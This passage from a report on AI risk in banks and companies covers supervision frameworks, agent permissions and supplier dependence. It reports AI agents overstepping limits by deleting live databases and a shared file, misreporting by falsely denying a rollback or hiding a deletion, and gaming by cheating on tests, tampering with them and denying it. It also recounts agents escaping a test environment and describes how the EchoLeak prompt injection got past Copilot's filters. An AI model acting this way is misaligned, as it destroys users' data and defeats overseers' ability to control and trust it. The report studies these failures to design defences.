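The framework does not bind banks. The OCC wrote it for examiners, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. They will surely read it anyway to see what examiners look for. An examiner who finds that a bank has no way to work without its LLM can raise the matter, but needs grounds outside the framework, such as an unsafe practice, to require a change.

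The OCC used AI to help prepare the document. According to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, which is human-in-the-loop control in the framework's terms.

### Other US documents

In February 2026, the US Treasury published the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general framework to finance and contains 230 control objectives. It is voluntary. A firm first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and the answers determine which objectives apply, so a small bank with one chatbot does not have to work through all 230. A firm that understates its use of AI will get too few objectives.

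The OCC's framework also applies only to the banks it supervises. States charter most US banks and license many other lenders and payment companies, and state examiners use their own procedures. Two banks that use the same LLM may therefore face different questions about it.

In April, the three federal agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such a request only invites comments, so any new guidance would come later. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's November framework gives its examiners some of the missing guidance, but it isn't the joint guidance that banks might eventually expect from the process.

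### The UK, the EU and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied its own model risk principles since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. The principles define models to include methods with qualitative outputs, so an LLM that summarises loan files could count as a model at a large bank in London but not at one in New York. To address harm to customers, the UK relies mainly on existing rules, including a duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and a regime that holds named senior managers responsible.

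The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes those that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection, although lawmakers have postponed the resulting duties. Under existing EU data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Having a loan officer sign a refusal may therefore not be enough to make the decision a human one.

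The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including generative models and agents. Institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Reliance is close to a measure of whether a process could continue without the model, which neither US definition includes.

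| Rules | LLM that summarises a loan file | LLM that scores the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | Not a model | Very probably a model |
| US guidance, 2026 | Excluded | Excluded because it is generative |
| UK model risk principles | Could be a model | A model |
| EU AI Act | Arguable, depending on its role in the assessment | High-risk |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Covered | Covered |

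The table shows only what each set of rules covers, and broad coverage does not guarantee good checking. A bank in Singapore could list every LLM it uses and test none of them well. A careful US bank could also apply the old routine to all of its LLMs without being required to.

### Flexible supervision and its critics

The main argument for the US approach is that detailed rules would soon be wrong. Regulators writing requirements for LLMs in 2023 would have had chatbots in mind and probably overlooked agents. The exclusion also means banks don't have to put LLMs through tests designed for regressions. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor argues that it removes uncertainty and encourages banks to innovate. That is valuable if an LLM helps analysts stop 812 frauds a month instead of 720, since a year's delay would let through about 1,100 more frauds.

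A bank now knows that the April guidance doesn't apply to its LLM, but it doesn't know what would count as adequate control. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a critical commentary in *American Banker*, argues that responsibility for agents now falls to every other part of a bank's governance, from procurement to internal audit. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another critical commentary there, advises banks to base their programmes on the risk rather than on the guidance's footnote.

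State attorneys general pose a more practical problem for banks that hoped for lighter regulation. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to test its lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals. The allegations were based on consumer protection and fair lending law, and didn't depend on whether federal guidance counted the software as a model. Dozens of attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress in 2025 not to block state AI laws.

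Lawsuits are a poor substitute for supervision because they come after the harm and only if someone notices it, which is unlikely for a missed money-laundering case or a summary that left out a second job. But they weaken the argument for leaving everything to banks' discretion, because a bank can follow every federal document and still have no evidence to show a court.

Regulators could expect banks to list every LLM use that affects customers or moves money, and to keep test results for the version in service. This modest requirement would answer much of the criticism without preventing changes to the technology. Neither duty depends on how a model works, so both would still apply when the models change. Many large banks probably do some of this already. The first of the two commentaries suggests a quick check, which is to ask a bank who is accountable for each AI agent in its critical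 processes and see whether its staff can answer without calling someone first.

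## Software agents with authority to act inside companies

A company can hold someone accountable for an agent only if somebody knows what the agent can do, which can be hard to find out. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails may also be able to change the payroll because its account has access to both systems.

### What an agent may read, change, spend and send

An agent's delegated authority is everything it may read, change, spend or send, together with the person or department on whose behalf it acts. Suppose that an accounts department uses an agent to pay suppliers. The department might give it this authority:

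| | What the agent may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Invoices and purchase orders | This department's only |
| Change | The payment status of an invoice | No access to suppliers' bank details |
| Spend | Pay suppliers on an approved list | £500 per payment, £5,000 per day |
| Send | Emails to those suppliers | No attachments |

The limits on an agent's authority depend on one another. An agent allowed to pay only approved suppliers can still pay anyone if it can also edit the suppliers' bank details.

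The table describes the authority the department intends the agent to have, but what the agent can actually do depends on the passwords and access tokens it can reach. An access token is a string of characters that opens a system to any software that presents it. If one of the tokens also opens the payroll system, the agent can change salaries even if its instructions forbid it.

### A user, a program or a deputy?

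Companies already have rules for accounts that belong to people and accounts that belong to programs. An agent fits neither well.

If a company treats the agent as a user, the agent logs in as the employee who started it and gets all of that employee's access rights. A human resources director who wants help with her calendar also gives the agent access to everyone's salary. The audit record attributes the agent's actions to her, as happens when a bank customer's agent uses the customer's password.

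A company that treats an agent as a program gives it its own account with fixed rights, as it would for backup software. The audit record then names the agent but not the employee who gave it the task. An assistant that serves 500 employees through such an account also needs access to everything any of them is allowed to see. Confidential data can therefore leak without an attack, for example when an intern asks about redundancies and the assistant draws its answer from the directors' files.

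It works better to treat the agent as a deputy, which has its own identity and acts for a named person on a named task. The deputy may do only what all three allow:

$$R = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{person}} \cap R_{\text{task}}$$

An agent that manages a director's calendar can't read salaries, although the director can, because the task doesn't require it. An agent working for an intern can't open the directors' files because the intern has no right to open them. Each entry in the audit record includes the agent, the employee and the task. An agent that runs every night isn't acting for a particular employee, so the company has to name an owner. If one agent hands work to another, it has to pass on the original employee's name and access limits.

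A program can be tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. LLM agents are easier to trick because any text they read can act as an instruction.

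### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then wrongly stated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

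The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still reach the live database, so nothing stopped its commands. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which its chief executive said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. The false statement about the rollback could have done as much harm as the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is generated text and poor evidence of the cause.

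A similar failure hit PocketOS in April 2026. The company sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Some of these firms cannot operate without it, according to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system meant for tests. When its credentials did not match, the agent deleted a storage volume holding live data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, instead of stopping to ask (Cybersecurity News, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database*, 2026). That single command also deleted the backups and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

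TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes three missing safeguards:

- The agent had access to a token that worked in the live system as well as in staging.
- Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
- The backups were on the same volume as the data.

Crane blamed these gaps more than the agent's behaviour. He chose the agent, so he is not neutral, but he is probably right. An employee with the same token could have deleted the volume by mistake, and any one of the three safeguards would have prevented the deletion or made it much easier to undo. Railway resolved the incident, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), but PocketOS's customers had already gone more than a day without the service.

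Nobody knows how often agents act against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, lists 44 cases in which they clearly did. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports and classes 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access. It rates 121 reports (3.4%) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. An LLM classified the reports, nobody verified them, and people are more likely to post about disasters than about tasks that went well. Neither collection counts successful tasks, so neither gives a failure rate.

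### Prompt injection and the EchoLeak flaw

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text. Training makes it favour instructions from the developer and the user, but does not guarantee that it will. Programmers largely solved a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but LLMs have no equally strict separation.

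EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. Copilot could read every email and file that the employee using it could open. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider with no access to Copilot could send the employee an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot find confidential information and pass it to the outsider. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual and did not need to click on anything.

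Microsoft had anticipated such attacks, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists three defences that failed: a classifier that looks for suspicious instructions, a filter on outgoing links and a list of permitted websites. The system lacked a firm boundary between outsiders' emails and the company's own files. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss described the basic flaw as the use of trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

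Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft released a first fix in April and found further problems in May, according to The Decoder, and Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft said no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used product had a serious security flaw, but not that anyone used it to steal data.

Partial defences are weaker than they look because attackers can keep trying. A filter that stops 99% of malicious emails has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts. The security startup Gray Swan ran a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and attacks succeeded against every model (Gray Swan's *Latest News*). Resistance still varies greatly between models. In Gray Swan's later tests, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, while attacks on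 Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time when testers had 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce that figure.

A company can get more certainty by restricting what the agent is connected to. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about such attacks, identifies three conditions that prompt injection needs to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. An agent that reads outsiders' emails and confidential files but can't send anything outside the company can't leak the files, though it may still mislead its user.

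Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside emails apart from internal documents, but acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. A sales team, for example, may want the assistant because it can compare a customer's email with the company's price list. The company could allow this but limit the assistant to documents that would cause little harm if they leaked.

### Faults between models and tools

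Agents often reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as customer database search. The agent runs inside another program, called the host. Many failures at these connections have little to do with the model.

In March 2026, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh published *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, the first large taxonomy of such faults. They collected 3,282 bug reports from public software projects, identified 407 that concerned MCP and classified them by where the fault arose.

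| Where the fault arose | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between server and tools | 31.7% | A tool receives a date in the wrong format |
| Between server and host | 28.6% | The host starts the server with the wrong settings |
| In the server's own set-up | 27.5% | A required software component is missing |
| Documentation | 6.9% | The installation guide is out of date |
| General programming | 5.3% | An ordinary coding mistake |

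Most of these faults are inconvenient but not dangerous, because a server that doesn't start can't do any harm. The more worrying faults are rare in the data. In five reports, a tool logged an operation as successful when it hadn't had the intended effect. Eleven reports concerned authorisation, a category that includes tools acting beyond their permitted scope. Two other reports involved information leaking from one session into another.

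The taxonomy probably understates silent faults, because users can report only the problems they notice. Suppose a refund tool logs "success" without moving any money. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and the company learns of the fault only when the customer complains. The company could catch this by having separate software check the account balance after each refund. In the researchers' survey of MCP developers, two-thirds had encountered faults in handling tools' responses, more than had encountered any other type.

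### Agents that game their success criteria

An agent usually works towards some sign of success, such as a passed test or a closed support ticket. Reward hacking means producing the sign without doing the task properly. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Its work would have passed a check of free disk space.

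In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with those from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
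| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps may not be. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. An average of 4.1% also doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in many environments or almost always in one of the 25. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are more useful to a buyer than the ranking. The rates don't carry over to everyday work, where many tasks offer less opportunity to cheat. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells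 private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating on tests makes agents look more capable than they are. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Searching the web for a published solution counted as cheating, although an employee might reasonably do the same at work. Some models also read the answer from the test's own files, which is harder to defend.

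Asking agents how they completed a task is not a reliable way to detect cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Human inspectors and LLM judges also miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore includes deliberate loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. A company could test its own agents this way, but the method can't measure how often they find loopholes that nobody planted.

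### Software that few people have read

Agents also write much of the software that companies rely on, and tests can miss serious faults in it. Suppose an agent writes a page where customers view their invoices, and the code checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. Any customer can then read everyone else's invoices, but the tests will still pass if they only open invoices that belong to the logged-in customer.

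In 2026, engineers used agents to rewrite very large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days. If the new version is about as long, Sumner would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, to read all of it in that time.

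GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read the code.

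Tests can establish more about a rewrite than about new software, because the old program provides the expected answers. Engineers can send the same recorded requests to both versions and investigate every difference. If 3 million typical requests produce none, the 3/*n* bound puts the rate of differences below one in a million. That is strong evidence, but a service with 50 million requests a day could still get about 50 of them wrong. The comparison also misses any faults that both versions share.

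The bound applies only to requests like the recorded ones. An attacker looks for unusual requests, and some faults appear only after weeks of continuous running or when two requests arrive at the same moment. For some dangers, the programming language gives better evidence than tests do. Rust's compiler rejects code that could cause certain memory errors, which are a common source of security holes, unless the programmer marks the code as "unsafe". This check covers every possible request. A Rust version that few people have read may therefore be safer in this respect than an older version that many people have read.

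Few companies have read all the software they run, which weakens the case against code written by agents. But conventional software usually has authors who know where to look when it fails. A company whose agents wrote the code may need another agent to explain it, and its programmers may not be able to tell whether the explanation is right.

The company also has to protect the tests from the agent. Reward Hacking in the Wild counts 45 user reports of agents tampering with tests. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. For a critical program, the company should keep a set of tests that the agent can neither see nor edit, and have people read the code that controls logins, payments and deletions.

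Staged release limits the damage from faults not found in testing. The company sends 1% of requests to the new version, compares its errors with those of the old version and gradually increases the share. With 50 million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 would appear about 50 times on the first day instead of 5,000. If the new version makes more errors, the company sends all requests back to the old one. This rollback restores the program but does not repair records that the new version has corrupted.

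### Limits that the model cannot override

Instructions help, but they don't guarantee that a model will comply. When Kouremetis warned models that cheating would mean automatic failure and listed what they must not do, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Companies therefore need limits that other software enforces.

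The principle of least privilege means giving an agent only the rights its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. In practice, the company issues a token that gives access to one system and expires after, say, an hour. If PocketOS's agent had been able to reach only a staging token, Railway would have refused to delete the live volume. Narrow rights will sometimes block legitimate work, which tempts busy staff to grant broad ones. It is safer to start with too few rights and add more when legitimate requests are refused.

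Replit separates test and live systems through DATABASE_URL, the setting that tells programs which database to use. Replit points this setting to the test database in the agent's sessions and to the live one in the published app, so a delete command from the agent reaches only test data. Replit's *Production Databases* states that the agent can't modify the live database, but the agent can still affect it indirectly, because changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one when the user publishes a new version. If the agent has removed the column that holds phone numbers, the user may delete every customer's phone number by publishing. Replit offers a preview in which the user can catch this first.

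If an agent's actions can be reversed, people have time to notice a mistake and undo it. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days before permanently deleting it. It also saves snapshots of an app's code, files and connected databases while the agent works, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. Backups protect against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete them. Restoring a database to its state at two o'clock also removes every order that arrived after that. A company can't take back a sent email, but it can hold the agent's emails in an outbox for ten minutes before they go out.

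Approval thresholds reserve a person's attention for the largest or least reversible actions. The accounts department's agent pays up to £500 by itself, and anything larger needs an employee's approval. A limit per payment is not enough, because an agent stuck in a loop could pay the same £500 invoice 200 times. With a daily cap as well,

$$\text{largest loss} = \text{daily cap} \times \text{days until someone notices}$$

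If the daily cap is £5,000 and staff check the account once a week, the agent can lose up to £35,000. Daily checks would reduce this to £5,000. A deletion has no monetary amount to cap, so whether it needs confirmation should depend on whether anyone can undo it. The confirmation request has to go to a person through a channel the agent can't use, since an agent that can call the delete function can probably confirm the deletion too.

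Logs show what happened if they come from the systems the agent acted on. An agent's own account may be wrong, as in Lemkin's case, and the MCP study found that even a tool's log may record a success that never happened. Logs also come too late to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

Agents may also produce more records than people can read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. METR (2026) had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to investigate, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. A company with far fewer specialists than METR would do better to set automatic alarms for a few events, such as a deletion or the use of a new credential,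 than to rely on reading everything afterwards.

### Who checks enterprise systems

Outside regulated uses such as lending, no authority normally examines a company's internal agents before they go live. If anyone does, it is the company's security team, which can list an agent's credentials, try to misuse them and attempt a harmless prompt injection. But the team can examine only the agents it knows about, and a sales manager can connect an agent to the customer database without telling the team.

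Companies send security questionnaires to their vendors. The questions tend to be about whether a protection exists, which is easier to answer than whether it works. In early 2025, Microsoft could have truthfully answered that Copilot had a filter against prompt injection, but the EchoLeak attack would still have got past it. A buyer learns more by asking which data the agent can read, which outside addresses it can contact and what the last independent attack on it achieved. Vendors may also offer a security certificate, which covers some of these questions for a stated date and scope.

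Contracts determine who pays for losses and who must give notice of security flaws. Many software contracts limit the vendor's liability to roughly a year's fees, which may be far less than the cost of a lost database. Customers could also ask for prompt notice of flaws. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but for months they also had no reason to restrict what Copilot could read. Prompt notice would have given them one, but it would probably have warned attackers too. A contract could instead require notice once the flaw is fixed, along with the records a customer needs to check whether anyone exploited it.

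Companies are not required to follow guidance from NIST or from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for LLM applications, and it published a separate list for agents in December 2025. In 2026, NIST began work on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions.

Much of the older security guidance already applies to agents. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of EchoLeak to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which includes least privilege, information flow control, boundary protection and audit records. Security teams have used these controls for years, but applying them to an agent is harder because its next action depends on whatever it has just read. The team therefore has to assume that the agent will eventually try everything its credentials permit.

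## Dependence on a few model suppliers

A company can restrict its agents' credentials, but the supplier of the model they run on decides when to update or retire that model and whom to serve. This dependence creates four separate problems, and a safeguard against one may not help with the others.

| Problem | What happens | When staff notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The model returns no answers | Almost immediately |
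| Silent change | The model starts to behave differently without the organisation's approval | When someone compares new answers with old ones |
| Withdrawal | The supplier or a government ends access to a model | On the day of the announcement, which may be days before access ends |
| Shared error | Several systems give the same wrong answer | When someone checks against an independent source |

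### Outages

On June 10, 2025, many requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine update that had cut many of its servers off from the network.

Some outages start at companies that the deploying organisation has never dealt with. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which routes and protects traffic for many websites, sent out a faulty configuration file. ChatGPT and Claude, which are run by competing companies, both became unreachable for many users. An office that kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could have lost both. In autumn 2026, a power outage at Google Cloud disrupted UK banks, according to a headline in Digital Journal.

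An outage can also interrupt an agent mid-task. Suppose a bank's agent sends a payment and then loses its model before it marks the invoice as paid. When the service returns, the agent finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. The bank can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and rejecting any payment that repeats one. Sandle (2026) argues in *When banking AI meets cloud failure* that keeping AI systems under control when the infrastructure around them breaks is a bigger engineering challenge for banks than keeping the model accurate.

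### How much a second supplier helps

A supplier that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If an organisation can switch instantly to a second supplier with the same record, and the two fail independently, both are down for

$$0.005^2 \times 8{,}760 \approx 0.22 \text{ hours} \approx 13 \text{ minutes}$$

Failures with a common cause, such as the Cloudflare fault, undo most of this gain. Let *U* be the share of time each supplier is down and *β* the share of that downtime with a cause that disables both. The share of time both are down is then

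$$U_{\text{both}} = \beta U + \left((1-\beta)U\right)^2$$

With *β* at 10%, both suppliers are down at the same time for about 4.6 hours a year, more than 20 times as long as if their failures were independent. Almost all of that comes from the first term. Adding a third supplier exposed to the same causes would save only about 11 minutes a year, whereas halving *β* would save more than two hours. An organisation should therefore ask its suppliers which clouds, network companies and login services they rely on before it pays for a third. It may find that two scribes from different vendors use the same model.

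The calculation assumes instant switching. If the first supplier's 44 hours of downtime are spread over 20 outages, and staff need 15 minutes to notice each one and switch, that adds another five hours of lost service a year. The second supplier may also be overloaded if many other customers switch to it at the same time. Claude and the search service Perplexity went down on the same day as ChatGPT in June 2024, possibly because ChatGPT's users had moved to them.

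An annual figure also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A hospital that can manage for a day without its AI scribe could tolerate 44 one-hour outages, but a single 44-hour outage would force it to cancel appointments.

### Silent changes

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that one fault sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software miss the most probable next token.

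None of these faults changed the model or its version name, so insisting on a fixed version would not have protected a customer. Anthropic's tests did not reveal the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, which made the complaints look inconsistent. The first fault began on August 5, and Anthropic took about a month to fix it.

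The rate of misrouted requests also depended on how customers accessed the model. For Sonnet 4, at most 0.18% of requests were misrouted through Amazon's cloud, against 16% through Anthropic directly. A hospital that compared the two routes could have found that the same model behaved differently.

In OpenAI's best-known case, an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later. The company later said that standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. It said some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

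OpenAI had announced that update, so customers could know that the model had changed, but not how. Greater agreeableness would matter most in a product that advises patients. A patient who wants to stop taking an antipsychotic needs a chatbot that disagrees, and a test of medical knowledge would not reveal that the chatbot had become more agreeable. Companies that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o through the developer interface did not receive the update.

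### Withdrawal of a model or of access

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. Developers kept their access to GPT-4o throughout, so the withdrawal mainly affected people and offices that had built their routines around ChatGPT.

A supplier can also cut off a single customer. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, said that Anthropic had ended nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Programmers who used Claude through Windsurf had no contract with Anthropic and no part in the dispute, but they lost reliable access to the model they had chosen. A hospital that rents an AI scribe from a small vendor faces the same risk.

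Governments can also end access. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use, and a judge blocked the order the following month. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes broader powers sought by the British government. The proposals would let ministers order organisations in health, energy and other critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier on national security grounds, or to disable products they already use. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. A hospital that received such an order about its model supplier could be unable to discuss the reason with neighbouring hospitals.

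Sometimes an organisation can't get the replacement model. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found suppliers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. A London bank that plans to move to its supplier's next model may have to wait for it.

### Shared errors

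Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

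This is what one would expect if suppliers train on much of the same text. Better models also make fewer errors, so the finding doesn't mean they are more dangerous. But an organisation gains less protection from a second model than it might expect from using two separate suppliers. Shared source material reduces that protection further. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, one misleading report led every model to the same serious mistake.

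Comparing two models' answers can still catch many errors. Suppose a hospital has two models choose billing codes for 10,000 visits, and each model is wrong on 200. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four visits. Suppose instead that each model is also wrong on half the visits the other gets wrong, so both are wrong on 100. If they choose the same code on 60% of those, 60 errors go undetected. Staff have to check the roughly 240 visits where the models disagree. Undetected errors fall from 200 to 60, compared with two or three if the models' errors were independent, but that reduction is probably enough to justify the cost.

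Using a second model to catch wrong answers costs more than using one to protect against outages. An outage is obvious, so a standby model needs to run only when the first one fails. To catch wrong answers, a hospital has to run both models on every visit and pay someone to settle the disagreements.

Shared errors also remove a person's chance of getting a different answer elsewhere. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all three will refuse about one good applicant in 8,000. If all three rely on a model that makes the same mistakes, they will all refuse one in 20. Each lender's error rate is still 5%, so a test at any one of them would show nothing unusual. The selloffs described earlier, by funds that share a model, have the same cause.

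### What UK financial firms reported in 2026

The Bank of England's survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also gives the best view of this dependence in one sector, though its results describe only the 196 firms that took part. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the outside share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%.

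The share of systems that firms rated highly material fell from 16% to 7%, but the number of these systems rose. Given the last figure, the number from outside suppliers must therefore have increased by at least half among the firms surveyed. Some of this increase may come from a different mix of firms. The ten firms with the most systems reported 43% of the total, so their purchasing decisions strongly affect these percentages.

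Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. 81% relied on contracts and assurances from vendors. A vendor's promise does not show that a system is safe and reliable, but a contract may entitle the bank to evidence. The most common governance difficulty, named by 54% of firms, was applying model risk management to vendors' models.

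When the FCA consulted about 140 firms in 2025, they similarly said it was hard to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fitted the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

According to DIGIT, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. In the 2024 survey, the top three accounted for 73% of cloud providers but only 44% of model providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. Models may have looked more diverse than they were, because competing models often run on the same clouds. Three banks with different model suppliers could all lose service if one cloud fails. These percentages are based on the number of relationships, so a small trial counts as much as a system that handles every payment.

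Few firms let agents act with broad autonomy, but 16% used them for automated communication with customers, and another 18% planned to within a year. When a model fails in these exchanges, customers notice before staff can step in. Of the firms surveyed, 40% rated critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern at present, and 63% expected it to be one over the next one to three years.

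### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Outage | Silent change | Withdrawal | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | No help | Prevents some changes | No help | No help |
| Regression tests | No help | Detect many changes | Speed up the move to another model | Reveal errors on the tested cases |
| Second supplier | Covers most outages | Offers somewhere to go | Offers somewhere to go | Reveals some errors if both models run |
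| Open-weight model run locally | Covers suppliers' outages | Prevents suppliers' changes | Prevents it | Reveals some errors if both models run |
| Manual fallback | Covers as much work as staff can do | Covers the gap once staff notice | Covers the gap during a move | Depends on staff judging independently |

A fixed version is a dated copy of a model that the supplier promises not to update. Using one has few drawbacks at first, but the organisation misses improvements, and the supplier eventually retires the copy. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice. In that time, a hospital that checks 500 notes a week could check about 4,300 from the replacement. If it found no serious errors, it would know only that the rate was below about one in 1,400. Suppliers also release new models often. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a review of AI in retail finance, counted more than 20 new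 frontier models (the most capable ones) between its start in late 2025 and its publication.

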